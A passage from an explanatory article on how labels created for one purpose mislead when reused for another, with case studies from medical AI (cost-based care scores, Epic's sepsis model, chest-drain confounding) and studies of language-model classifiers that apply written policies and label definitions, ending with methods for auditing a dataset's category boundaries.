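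They also compared translation with domain adaptation, which leaves the labels alone and tries to make the model's internal features for the two sets of pictures more alike. When Liao and colleagues trained on several labelled datasets, correcting the labels alone could help more than standard domain adaptation methods did, which suggests that differences in how the pictures looked were not the main obstacle. Part of the mismatch they corrected concerns how annotators draw boxes, which may depend more on each dataset's drawing conventions than on its purpose. A translator can also restore only the distinctions that a picture shows. It can find the cyclists among COCO's people, but it could not tell from a photograph of a mushroom whether a field guide had listed it as poisonous or merely doubtful.

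## What has this done in medical systems?

Medical developers often take their labels from hospital records, but the same illness can look different in each kind of record. *This ground truth is muddy anyway* (Högberg, 2025), a study of researchers who build medical AI, cites Mol's earlier work on how one condition takes several forms. A patient feels it as pain when walking, a radiologist sees it in an image, and a pathologist sees it in the state of the veins. A developer who takes labels from one of these sources may be building a model for the wrong user.

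A medical model might disappoint for reasons other than a mismatch of purposes. The labels may be poor for any purpose, the model may have learned an irrelevant cue, or the hospital's patients may differ from those in the training data.

### Using cost to find the sickest patients

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programs are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who gets a place. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used commercial model at a large academic hospital. The model used one year's insurance claims to predict how much a patient's care would cost the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost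 for enrolment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Insurers keep claims records to work out what to pay. These records capture costs well, so they suit an insurer that needs to predict costs for next year's budget. Cost was also a defensible label for the care program, which aimed partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the whole industry used cost as a label, and that the Society of Actuaries judged ten leading models by how well they predicted it.

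The hospital, however, was using the score to find the people who most needed care. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

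The scores were misleading because Black patients' care had cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, even though everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including transport, work and childcare commitments, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases.

As with arrest records, testing the model against its own labels would not have exposed the problem. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995, so the model predicted cost about equally well for both. The researchers found the problem because they also had the patients' medical records.

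To estimate how much the gap disadvantaged Black patients, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real program couldn't do exactly this, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year being predicted. The researchers therefore also trained three new models on the same data, each with a different label, and looked at each model's highest-scoring 3% of patients.

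| Training label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models used the same patients and the same kinds of input, so the differences between them must come from the label. The model trained on cost was the best at finding expensive patients, so cost was a good label for that purpose. But an insurer that wanted the program to save money would probably have done better to predict avoidable costs. These programs work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on things like primary care.

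Doctors corrected little of the bias. About 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The study didn't measure how many people became sicker because they missed a place.

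*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets With Subgroup Learnability* (2025) returned to this case and found that 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. The method still requires that someone has already recorded a better label.

### Predicting what doctors already suspect

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of the people who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to know who is developing it. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model regularly scores each patient from 0 to 100 and can alert staff when the score is high. In a statement reported by TechTarget, Epic said the model was meant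 to identify patients whose sepsis was harder to recognise and might otherwise be missed.

Epic developed its sepsis prediction model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic labelled a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

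Hospitals use billing codes to get paid and treatment orders to tell staff what to do. Together they show which patients clinicians recognised as having sepsis, and when. Patients whose sepsis everyone missed would probably be labelled as not having it, although they were the ones Epic most wanted to find.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at Michigan tested the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays, using a definition of sepsis closer to the one that Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use. They measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model alerted staff about nearly one in five patients, of whom only 12% had sepsis. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in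 Intensive Care*, a review of such systems, reports that the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two teams defined sepsis and its onset differently.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the model could identify patients with sepsis before their doctors did. The study used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

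| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians had acted, the model was no better than guessing. One likely reason is that it used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor was already treating the patient. This would be a problem even if the labels were perfect.

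Predicting sepsis earlier is also harder because there is less information about the patient. To see how much this mattered, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. When they excluded predictions made after treatment orders, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. So a large part of the Epic model's drop may have occurred because earlier prediction is harder, and the rest is consistent with the model having relied on doctors' suspicions.

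Differences between patients matter too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. This could explain some of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's, but not the differences in the table, because the table's figures come from one group of patients. The billing labels were also imprecise for almost any clinical purpose, because hospitals and departments bill differently.

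According to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic responded to the 2024 study by saying that other organisations had used the model in different workflows and reported benefits for patients. Patients could benefit even if the model rarely flags sepsis before staff suspect it, since an alert could prompt staff to act sooner.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of onset, relied less on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at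 four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians appeared to recognise sepsis, its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

This is a substantial improvement, though Epic changed the type of model as well as the labels and inputs, so we can't tell how much the new definition helped. False alarms remain common. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study didn't test whether the new version saves lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

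The new test also depends on what clinicians did. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected only if the patient had a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. As they acknowledge, this leaves out anyone whose sepsis was never treated. A model that correctly identified such a patient would be marked wrong.

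The timing of the label may not suit doctors either. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* surveyed 153 clinicians using descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians wanted to start antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the new model's median warning came between 1.9 and 10.3 hours before that point, depending on the health system, so some correct warnings might come too late to be much use. But the survey included only sepsis cases, so it doesn't show how many patients without sepsis these clinicians would have treated unnecessarily.

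### Collapsed lungs that have already been treated

A radiologist writes a chest X-ray report to answer a question from the doctor who ordered it. If the doctor already knows that a patient has a collapsed lung and wants to check the position of a tube, the radiologist may describe the tube and barely mention the lung. That works for the doctor, but a developer who turns the report into labels may mark a condition as absent because the radiologist didn't repeat it.

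ChestX-ray14, a public dataset widely used to train and compare models, has labels extracted from such reports. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody verified the labels image by image. It also cites 2020 work by Oakden-Rayner, who found problems including positive labels on X-rays taken after treatment.

Doctors often treat pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that most of the X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" showed a drain. Those patients were at much lower risk because doctors had already found and treated the collapsed lung. The model they tested did far worse on patients without drains than its overall score suggested.

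Suppose 80 of 100 collapsed lungs in a test set have drains, and a model finds 95% of those but only half of the other 20. It will find 86 of the 100. If an emergency department then uses it on newly arrived patients, few of whom have drains, it will miss about half of the collapsed lungs.

Someone studying everyone who has had a collapsed lung can reasonably give treated and untreated patients the same label. But an emergency department needs to separate them, because a treated patient doesn't need an urgent alert.

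The drains are also a spurious cue. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models were consistently more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was present, including in patients labelled as not having the condition. That can cause false alarms for any user, so the emergency department's different purpose is only part of the problem. A model could learn the same shortcut from labels made for emergencies if most of the positive examples contained drains.

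The patients with and without drains came from the same dataset, so a change in patient population can't explain the original finding. But the failure would be worse in a hospital where fewer patients had drains.

Some datasets have more careful labels. In SIIM-ACR, which *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* used to repeat its main analysis, a radiologist outlined each collapsed lung. The outlines show where the collapse is, but not whether it has been treated. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had to get drain labels for SIIM-ACR from another team. CheXpert, another large chest X-ray dataset, had no drain labels, so the researchers trained a model on a small annotated subset to find the drains, then discarded images with uncertain predictions. The radiologists who first read these X-rays could presumably see the drains,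 but neither dataset recorded them.

These studies tested models on stored images, so they don't show whether any patients were harmed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found uneven performance in a set of bone X-rays, but considered this unlikely to affect care because the affected subgroup, degenerative disease, is rarely a significant or unexpected finding.

### Five tools that disappointed a hospital

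*Is AI Ground Truth Really 'True'?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes a major US hospital where managers tried out five AI tools. All five had high accuracy scores, based on labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations in practice. The managers began to question the labels. Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that the labels captured the experts' answers ("know-what") but left out how the experts deal with uncertainty before reaching an answer ("know-how").

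*The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (2023) gives a detailed example, based on 11 months of observation and more than 40 interviews. One tool classified mammograms as likely cancer or likely benign. The developers asked a panel of radiologists to supply the correct answers for testing it by judging each case from a single mammogram, the same information the tool received. The tool outperformed every expert in the test, and the result made headlines.

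The hospital's managers learned about the panel while deciding how to test the tool on their own patients, and they considered it dangerous to validate a diagnosis against a panel's opinion of one image. The best check is a biopsy and the patient's long-term health. Where a biopsy isn't appropriate, radiologists compare several images, examine the patient, consider family history and follow up over time. The test had shown that the tool could match that opinion, but the hospital wanted to know whether it could find cancer.

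This is mostly a case of a poor proxy. The developers and the hospital both wanted to detect cancer, so biopsy results would have been better labels for them. The panel's opinions would mainly suit someone comparing software with radiologists under identical conditions. Developers may still choose a panel because most patients never have a biopsy, and collecting long-term results is slow and expensive.

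The study explains less about why the other tools disappointed. Lebovitz and colleagues observed how managers evaluated the tools but didn't retrain any with different labels, so unfamiliar patients or equipment could also have contributed. The hospital found the problems during pilot studies. After examining the mammogram tool, the managers decided to work with their own data scientists on a new one with better labels.

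That solution is harder when experts have no agreed standard. Lebovitz and colleagues found that no single method of checking the outline of a brain tumour was accepted as correct. A surgeon deciding how much tissue to remove might want a different outline from a doctor checking whether the tumour has grown, so a developer would need to know which of them will use the tool before asking anyone to draw the outline.

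## Do language models given a written definition solve the problem?

A developer who doesn't yet know who will use a system might want to leave the category boundary open. Language models seem to allow this because they can read a definition each time they label something. If one user asked for animals that are safe to cuddle and another asked for felines, the same model would label a tiger differently for each. Nobody would have to collect new labels or retrain the model, and anyone could read the definition to see where the boundary was. But this works only if the model follows the definition even when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

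### Classifiers that read a policy

Companies use safety classifiers to find harmful posts and chatbot answers. Many of these classifiers learn a fixed list of harms, such as violence and self-harm, so a company with other concerns has to train its own classifier. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Air Canada, which was held responsible for refunds that its chatbot had mistakenly offered, an error that isn't on any standard list of harms.

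Other classifiers take the rules as input. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which receives a written policy along with the content to check. It reasons in writing about how the policy applies, then gives a label (OpenAI, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, 2025). A developer can move the boundary by editing the policy. OpenAI has published policies for protecting teenagers, which cover topics such as harmful body ideals and age-restricted goods.

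Some classifiers skip the written reasoning to save time. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes how Google's ShieldGemma reads a policy and a piece of content, then uses how likely it is to answer "Yes" rather than "No" to estimate the probability that the content breaks the policy.

A classifier that has learned what hate speech usually looks like can get most answers right without using the policy it is given. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this shortcut. They wrote policies, from very permissive to very strict, for seven kinds of harm, and trained a model on the same posts with different labels under different policies. The model had to use the policy because it couldn't learn a single label for each post.

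This training needs policies that give one clear answer for each post. To find ambiguities, the team had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning, labelled posts under both versions, and inspected the posts whose labels differed. They revised each policy until the two versions gave nearly the same labels. They also avoided rules that depend on whether a claim is true or on what its author intended, so the method may not suit purposes that need such rules.

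### Results on unfamiliar policies

Most of these studies report an F1 score, which combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect model scores 100%.

Hoover and colleagues wrote 543 test conversations with rules that were not in their training data. Llama Guard 3, a classifier trained on a fixed list of categories, scored 13.1%, even though users can add their own. Some conversations also contained attempts to trick the chatbot or violations spread over several turns, so unfamiliar rules were not the only difficulty.

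Chakrabarti and colleagues tested their model on policies and posts they had held back from training. It scored 91% for hate speech, while GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, scored 87%. For harassment, it scored 73% and GPT-4o scored 30%. The held-back policies were variations on the training policies and had the same format, so another company's policy might be harder to follow. On Ethos, a hate speech dataset from other researchers, the two models tied at 84%. *Shieldstral* (2026), a smaller classifier, scored 91.3% on a test with finely divided categories, where it received each category as a question in ordinary language.

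OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right about all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for the model that gpt-oss-safeguard was built from. These scores are low partly because the test is strict. If its mistakes were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would be right about all five only 47% of the time.

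OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for developers who lack enough examples to train a good classifier for each risk. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer with a settled purpose and plenty of labels made for it may therefore be better off with an ordinary classifier.

Training a model on some written policies may not help it much with others. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding policies to a small model's training raised its score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a test with similar policies, but made little difference on two other tests.

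### When the model already has a definition

In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez tested what happens when a model's concept of a category differs from the user's. They used toxicity because researchers define it in many ways, as the earlier comparison of abuse datasets showed. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), their summary for general readers, gives the example of telling another player "you are awful at this". A gaming company might call that toxic, but it isn't hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group.

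The team tested nine models: three Llama models, three from Mistral, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5. Each model labelled 1,000 posts from each of five datasets. Two of the datasets came from social media, and the others from game chat, comments on Fox News stories and an online forum. The researchers varied what the prompt contained:

- only the name of the task
- the dataset's own definition
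- four labelled examples, with or without the definition
- examples chosen by an automatic prompt optimiser, with or without the definition
- one of six definitions borrowed from other datasets

To find out what concept of toxicity a model already had, the researchers prompted it to explain in its own words what makes content toxic. They used six language-processing programs to measure how close in meaning this explanation was to the dataset's definition, and averaged the results. They added a sixth dataset for this analysis, giving 54 combinations of model and dataset.

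When the prompt contained only the task name, a closer match tended to go with more accurate labels. The correlation was 0.74, but much of that arose because some datasets were harder than others. After the team removed the average differences between datasets, a partial correlation of 0.41 remained (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62), so the match accounts for roughly a sixth (0.41 squared) of the remaining variation in accuracy. Accuracy had no such positive relationship with any of three measures of whether a model had memorised the posts. The researchers did not change any model's concept of toxicity, so the result doesn't show that a closer match causes better labels.

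Adding the dataset's own definition to the prompt raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Better prompts corrected 34.8% of the errors that models made when given only the task name. They corrected 51.8% of the errors made with a stated confidence of 60–70%, but only 20.8% of those made with a stated confidence above 90%.

The models were wrong about a fifth of the time, so correcting a third of their errors should have added about 7 points to their accuracy. None of the better prompts raised the average by more than 1.7 points, so the prompts must also have turned many correct answers into wrong ones.

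Some of the uncorrected "errors" may come from the labels rather than the models. Annotators given only a short definition may fall back on their own views, as they apparently did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. If that happened with these toxicity datasets, the output of a model that followed the written definition exactly would sometimes differ from the labels.

### Borrowed definitions

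The table shows how accurately the models reproduced the datasets' labels with each definition, how the definition changed the share of posts they flagged, and their stated confidence.

| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Shift in share flagged | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 82.0% | (baseline) | 88.1% |
| Hate speech (Fox News comments) | 82.6% | −7.2 points | 90.6% |
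| Hate speech (Twitter) | 78.5% | −12.1 points | 88.1% |
| Toxicity (GameTox, a game chat dataset) | 79.6% | +0.5 points | 86.5% |
| Offensive language (OLID, a social media dataset) | 81.9% | +5.1 points | 89.1% |
| General toxicity | 81.1% | +8.8 points | 85.0% |
| Gaming toxicity | 76.4% | +13.1 points | 88.5% |

The models clearly responded to the definitions, flagging fewer posts under narrow definitions of hate speech and more under broad definitions of toxicity. A user with a new purpose would want this change, but the study scored the models against the old labels. A model that applied a narrower definition perfectly would therefore lose accuracy on every post that the old labels included and the new definition excluded.

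The effect on accuracy was often small. The Fox News definition gave slightly higher accuracy than the datasets' own definitions, and the OLID definition gave about the same. The definitions may have only partly affected the models' labels, or they may put most posts in the same categories. Testing this would require labeling the same posts under the borrowed definitions.

Accuracy is also a crude measure here because most of the posts were harmless. If the samples had the same proportions as the full datasets, a model that never flagged anything would have been about 76% accurate on average, almost the same as the score with the gaming definition. The choice of definition also had larger effects on particular datasets than on the averages. For the Fox News comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% with the gaming definition to 78.4% with the one from Twitter.

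The models' stated confidence stayed at about 85–91% whichever definition they received, so a company that pasted the wrong policy into its prompt could not tell from those figures that it had made a mistake. Casanova and colleagues don't conclude that the models should have detected the mistake. A model can apply a definition to a post with high confidence without having information about whether the user chose the right one.

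### The name or the definition?

Political scientists use annotation guidelines, which they call codebooks, to turn news reports into data. Two codebooks can set different boundaries for the same label. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, note that the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue. CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest class. A model that relies on the everyday meaning of "protest" will give both projects the same labels, so some labels will be wrong for at least one of them.

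Halterman and Keith tested whether models were using the codebook. In one test, they added a rule to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document mentions an elephant, and a sentence about elephants to the document. A model that follows the codebook should reject the category only when both additions are present. The two models they tested did poorly. The models also did worse when the labels' names were replaced with generic ones such as "LABEL_1" or swapped between definitions. In one comparison, deleting the definitions and leaving only the names improved the results.

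Better guidelines do help. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, used a codebook in which announcing a hunger strike is a threat, carrying it out is a protest, and ending it after negotiations is a concession. Four models averaged an F1 of 45.7% when given only the category names, and 63.3% when given definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. But when the researchers listed the same categories in reverse order, 21.2% of the labels changed. Accuracy only went from 61.9% to 62.5%, so a user who checked only the overall score would not have noticed that the labels had changed.

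He and colleagues also found that models use definitions when names are uninformative. With generic names, models given the definitions scored 52–63%, depending on the prompting method, while models given only labelled examples scored 15%. When the team swapped the names, no method scored above 20%. They caution that parts of the prompt still used the names in their original sense, so the models received conflicting instructions.

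In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reassigned definitions in the same way on three sets of political texts. Mistral-7B, a small model, followed the new definitions for only 3–13% of documents and gave the original label for 21–56%. On all three datasets, additional training on the original labels made Mistral-7B and another small model more likely to give the original label.

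Examples in the prompt had a much stronger effect. When Mistral-7B received the new definitions and examples that still had their old labels, it scored about 2% against the new definitions. It scored 49–70% when the examples' labels matched the new definitions. A developer who rewrites a definition but leaves the old examples in the prompt may therefore still get the old boundary.

One response is to define the category by examples. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a content moderation system that looks up similar past cases and chooses a label by a vote among their labels. When the policy changes, moderators edit the library of cases instead of retraining the model or rewriting its prompt. The researchers tested the system on 50,000 notes, 10,000 of which had a different label after a policy change. Somebody still has to decide which past cases a new policy affects.

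Swapping names is a harsher test than most changes of purpose. A user might narrow the definition of "protest" but wouldn't replace it with the definition of "assassination", and that swap might confuse a person too. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't measure whether models can learn a new boundary.

The everyday meaning of a name probably matters most when the name is familiar. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* that written definitions helped more with specialised tasks than with general ones. A developer who needs an unusual category boundary might therefore do better to use a new name, such as "safe to cuddle", than to redefine "cat".

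### Newer models and changing rules

The models in the ICML study and the codebook tests date from 2023 to 2025 and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, and its design comes closer to a real change of purpose. Models were shown the same image under different policies. For example, one policy might allow nudity in medical or educational images, while a policy for families blocks it everywhere. The benchmark has 265 images and 28 policies, and nearly every image is acceptable under some combinations of policies but not others.

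The researchers paired cases that had the same image but different correct answers, and gave credit only if a model got both right. A model that chose between "allow" and "block" at random would get credit for at most about a quarter of the pairs.

| Model | Accuracy | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B (the team's own) | 78.1% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% |
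| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8% | 4.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6% |

The last two models usually gave the same answer regardless of the policy. The general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI did much better, but failed on about half the pairs. People who took the test without seeing the answers were right 88–90% of the time, so most policies were clear enough to follow.

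Song and colleagues trained their own model on pairs like these, much as Chakrabarti and colleagues had trained theirs on contradictory policies. Song's model learned to change its answer when the policy changed, but its accuracy fell from 86.3% on the kinds of policy used in training to 69.9% on new kinds. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.3% on the new kinds. A model trained on a single policy can do much worse. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes a model that was trained on one extreme policy and then called every image safe, whichever policy it received.

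In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested text classifiers for the same weakness. They took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, which Hoover and colleagues trained to follow users' own rules, correctly changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first. Written reasoning also made its verdicts more consistent when the researchers shuffled the rules.

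None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may follow definitions much more reliably. But a model that follows a definition perfectly will also reproduce the definition's gaps. In *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), Halterman and Keith argue that a more accurate model can't correct the bias caused by an incomplete definition. For example, a model that perfectly followed the earlier definition of a cat by its whiskers, paws and claws would label tigers as cats.

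## How can a hidden boundary be found and redrawn?

Someone about to reuse a dataset can look for its category boundary before training anything. The check has four steps:

1. Trace the labels to their first use. A download page may describe only the latest version, so this means following the citations back to whoever first assigned the labels, and looking for guidelines, cut-offs and merged classes.
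2. List the types of item that the source purpose and the new purpose might treat differently.
3. Ask annotators who know the new purpose to relabel a random sample, and a separate sample of each type on the list. They shouldn't see the old labels, which might sway them.
4. Estimate the boundary disagreement rate from all the samples together.

The audits of time-series and encrypted-traffic datasets described earlier applied the first step to whole collections. If the developer can't trace any guidelines, they have to work out the boundary from examples, so the samples matter more.

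### A sample with no tigers in it

Suppose a cat shelter wants software that finds pet cats, and a developer has 100,000 photographs in which zoologists labelled every feline "cat". The developer relabels 300 random photographs for the shelter and finds no disagreements with the zoologists' labels. If the shelter's labels would differ from the zoologists' on 1% of the collection, the chance of finding no disagreements in 300 photographs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the labels would differ on no more than about 1% of the collection. For other sample sizes with no disagreements, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items checked.

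In a set of 100,000 photographs, an error rate of 1% would still mean 1,000 wrong labels. If 100 of the photographs show tigers, there is a 74% chance that a random sample of 300 includes none of them. Someone would have to label about 3,000 randomly chosen photographs to find three tigers on average.

It is cheaper to go looking for them. The developer could search the captions for "tiger", or use a program that finds pictures matching a description, and relabel 30 of the results. Suppose all 30 need a different label for the shelter. The developer also finds 400 photographs of crosses between pet and wild cats, and the shelter would reject half of a sample of 30. The overall rate is each type's own rate multiplied by its share of the collection, added up:

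d = (0.1% × 100%) + (0.4% × 50%) + (99.5% × rate for everything else)

Tigers and crosses together contribute 0.3 percentage points. The random sample shows that everything else probably adds no more than about 1 point.

With a separate rate for each type, the developer can also recalculate the total for a different mix of animals, such as a zoo's, without relabelling anything.

Small samples are better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If the shelter had agreed with the zoologists about all 30 crosses, the true disagreement rate for crosses could still have been nearly 10%. The developer also can't sample a type that nobody thought to list.

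### Asking other people for the hard cases

For *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021), Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease asked workers on Mechanical Turk to find hard cases before any labelling began. The labelling question was "Is there a dog in this image?" Someone training a self-driving car might care only about animals the car must avoid, while an online shop might want its product search to include toy dogs. The workers searched Google Images for pictures where the answer was unclear and gave each one a short tag. The researchers, acting as the client, ruled on these cases and added their rulings to the instructions. Other workers then labelled the images.

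One worker submitted a Chihuahua with the tag "toy dog", and the researchers learned that the phrase also means a small breed. Another submitted a picture of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers realised he was a television personality called Dog the Bounty Hunter. When workers could see what earlier workers had found, 14 of 15 submissions were suitable, compared with 9 of 15 when they searched alone. But the number of useful new types rose only from four to five.

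The researchers tested the instructions on 40 pictures, with nine workers labelling each one. For four of the six tasks, the table shows how often workers gave the label the client wanted.

| Question | What the client wanted | No examples | Random examples | Tags for ambiguous types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | Dogs only | 75.6% | 83.0% | 91.0% |
| Is there a dog? | Dogs, wolves and foxes | 70.1% | 66.4% | 91.0% |
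| Is there a toy dog? | Small breeds | 69.1% | 78.7% | 91.0% |
| Is there a toy dog? | Stuffed toys and robots | 92.9% | 96.0% | 96.9% |

The tags helped most when the client wanted something unexpected. When wolves and foxes were supposed to count as dogs, workers who saw random examples labelled 98.6% of the unambiguous pictures correctly but only 41.7% of the ambiguous ones. A majority vote among nine workers gave the wrong answer on the ambiguous pictures, so hiring more workers would not have helped. Workers could also extend a ruling to similar cases. After reading that robot dogs didn't count, they rejected every stuffed toy, even though the instructions never mentioned them.

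The researchers filled the test with ambiguous pictures, so the improvement would be smaller in an ordinary collection. The method requires an extra round of paid searching and some of the client's time. It doesn't depend on anything the old dataset's makers saved, but the rulings only affect future labels. For someone reusing a dataset, the method is mainly useful for producing the list of types to sample.

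Language models can now help find a hidden boundary. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for people who start with only a vague idea of a category, such as "healthy food". The tool suggests narrower categories, such as fresh fruit and fried fast food, and the user decides which to include. A language model then proposes borderline cases, such as salads with a heavy mayonnaise dressing, and the tool finds matching pictures for the user to label. When the user disagrees with the tool's classifier, they explain why, and the tool rewrites the definition.

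Wang and colleagues decided against showing people the pictures that the classifier is least sure about, because these models can be very confident about pictures that people find ambiguous. They tested the tool with non-experts in 18 90-minute sessions. The resulting classifiers had F1 scores 7.5% higher than those from a method in which a language model divided up the category by itself, and just over 3% higher than when people worked through the cases without the tool's help. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a person think about the borderline cases.

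### Groups that can cross the boundary

People often change their minds about a category while labelling. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues call this "concept evolution" in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014). In a later talk about this work, *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (2016), Amershi reports that nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times. For six of the nine, the label changes went significantly more in one direction than the other, which suggests that they had moved the boundary and weren't just making slips.

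These experts had the same task both times, so some labels will probably differ in a reuse check even if the two purposes are identical. To find out how many, the annotators can also label part of the sample for the source purpose. If those labels differ from the old ones almost as often as the labels for the new purpose do, the boundary may not be the problem.

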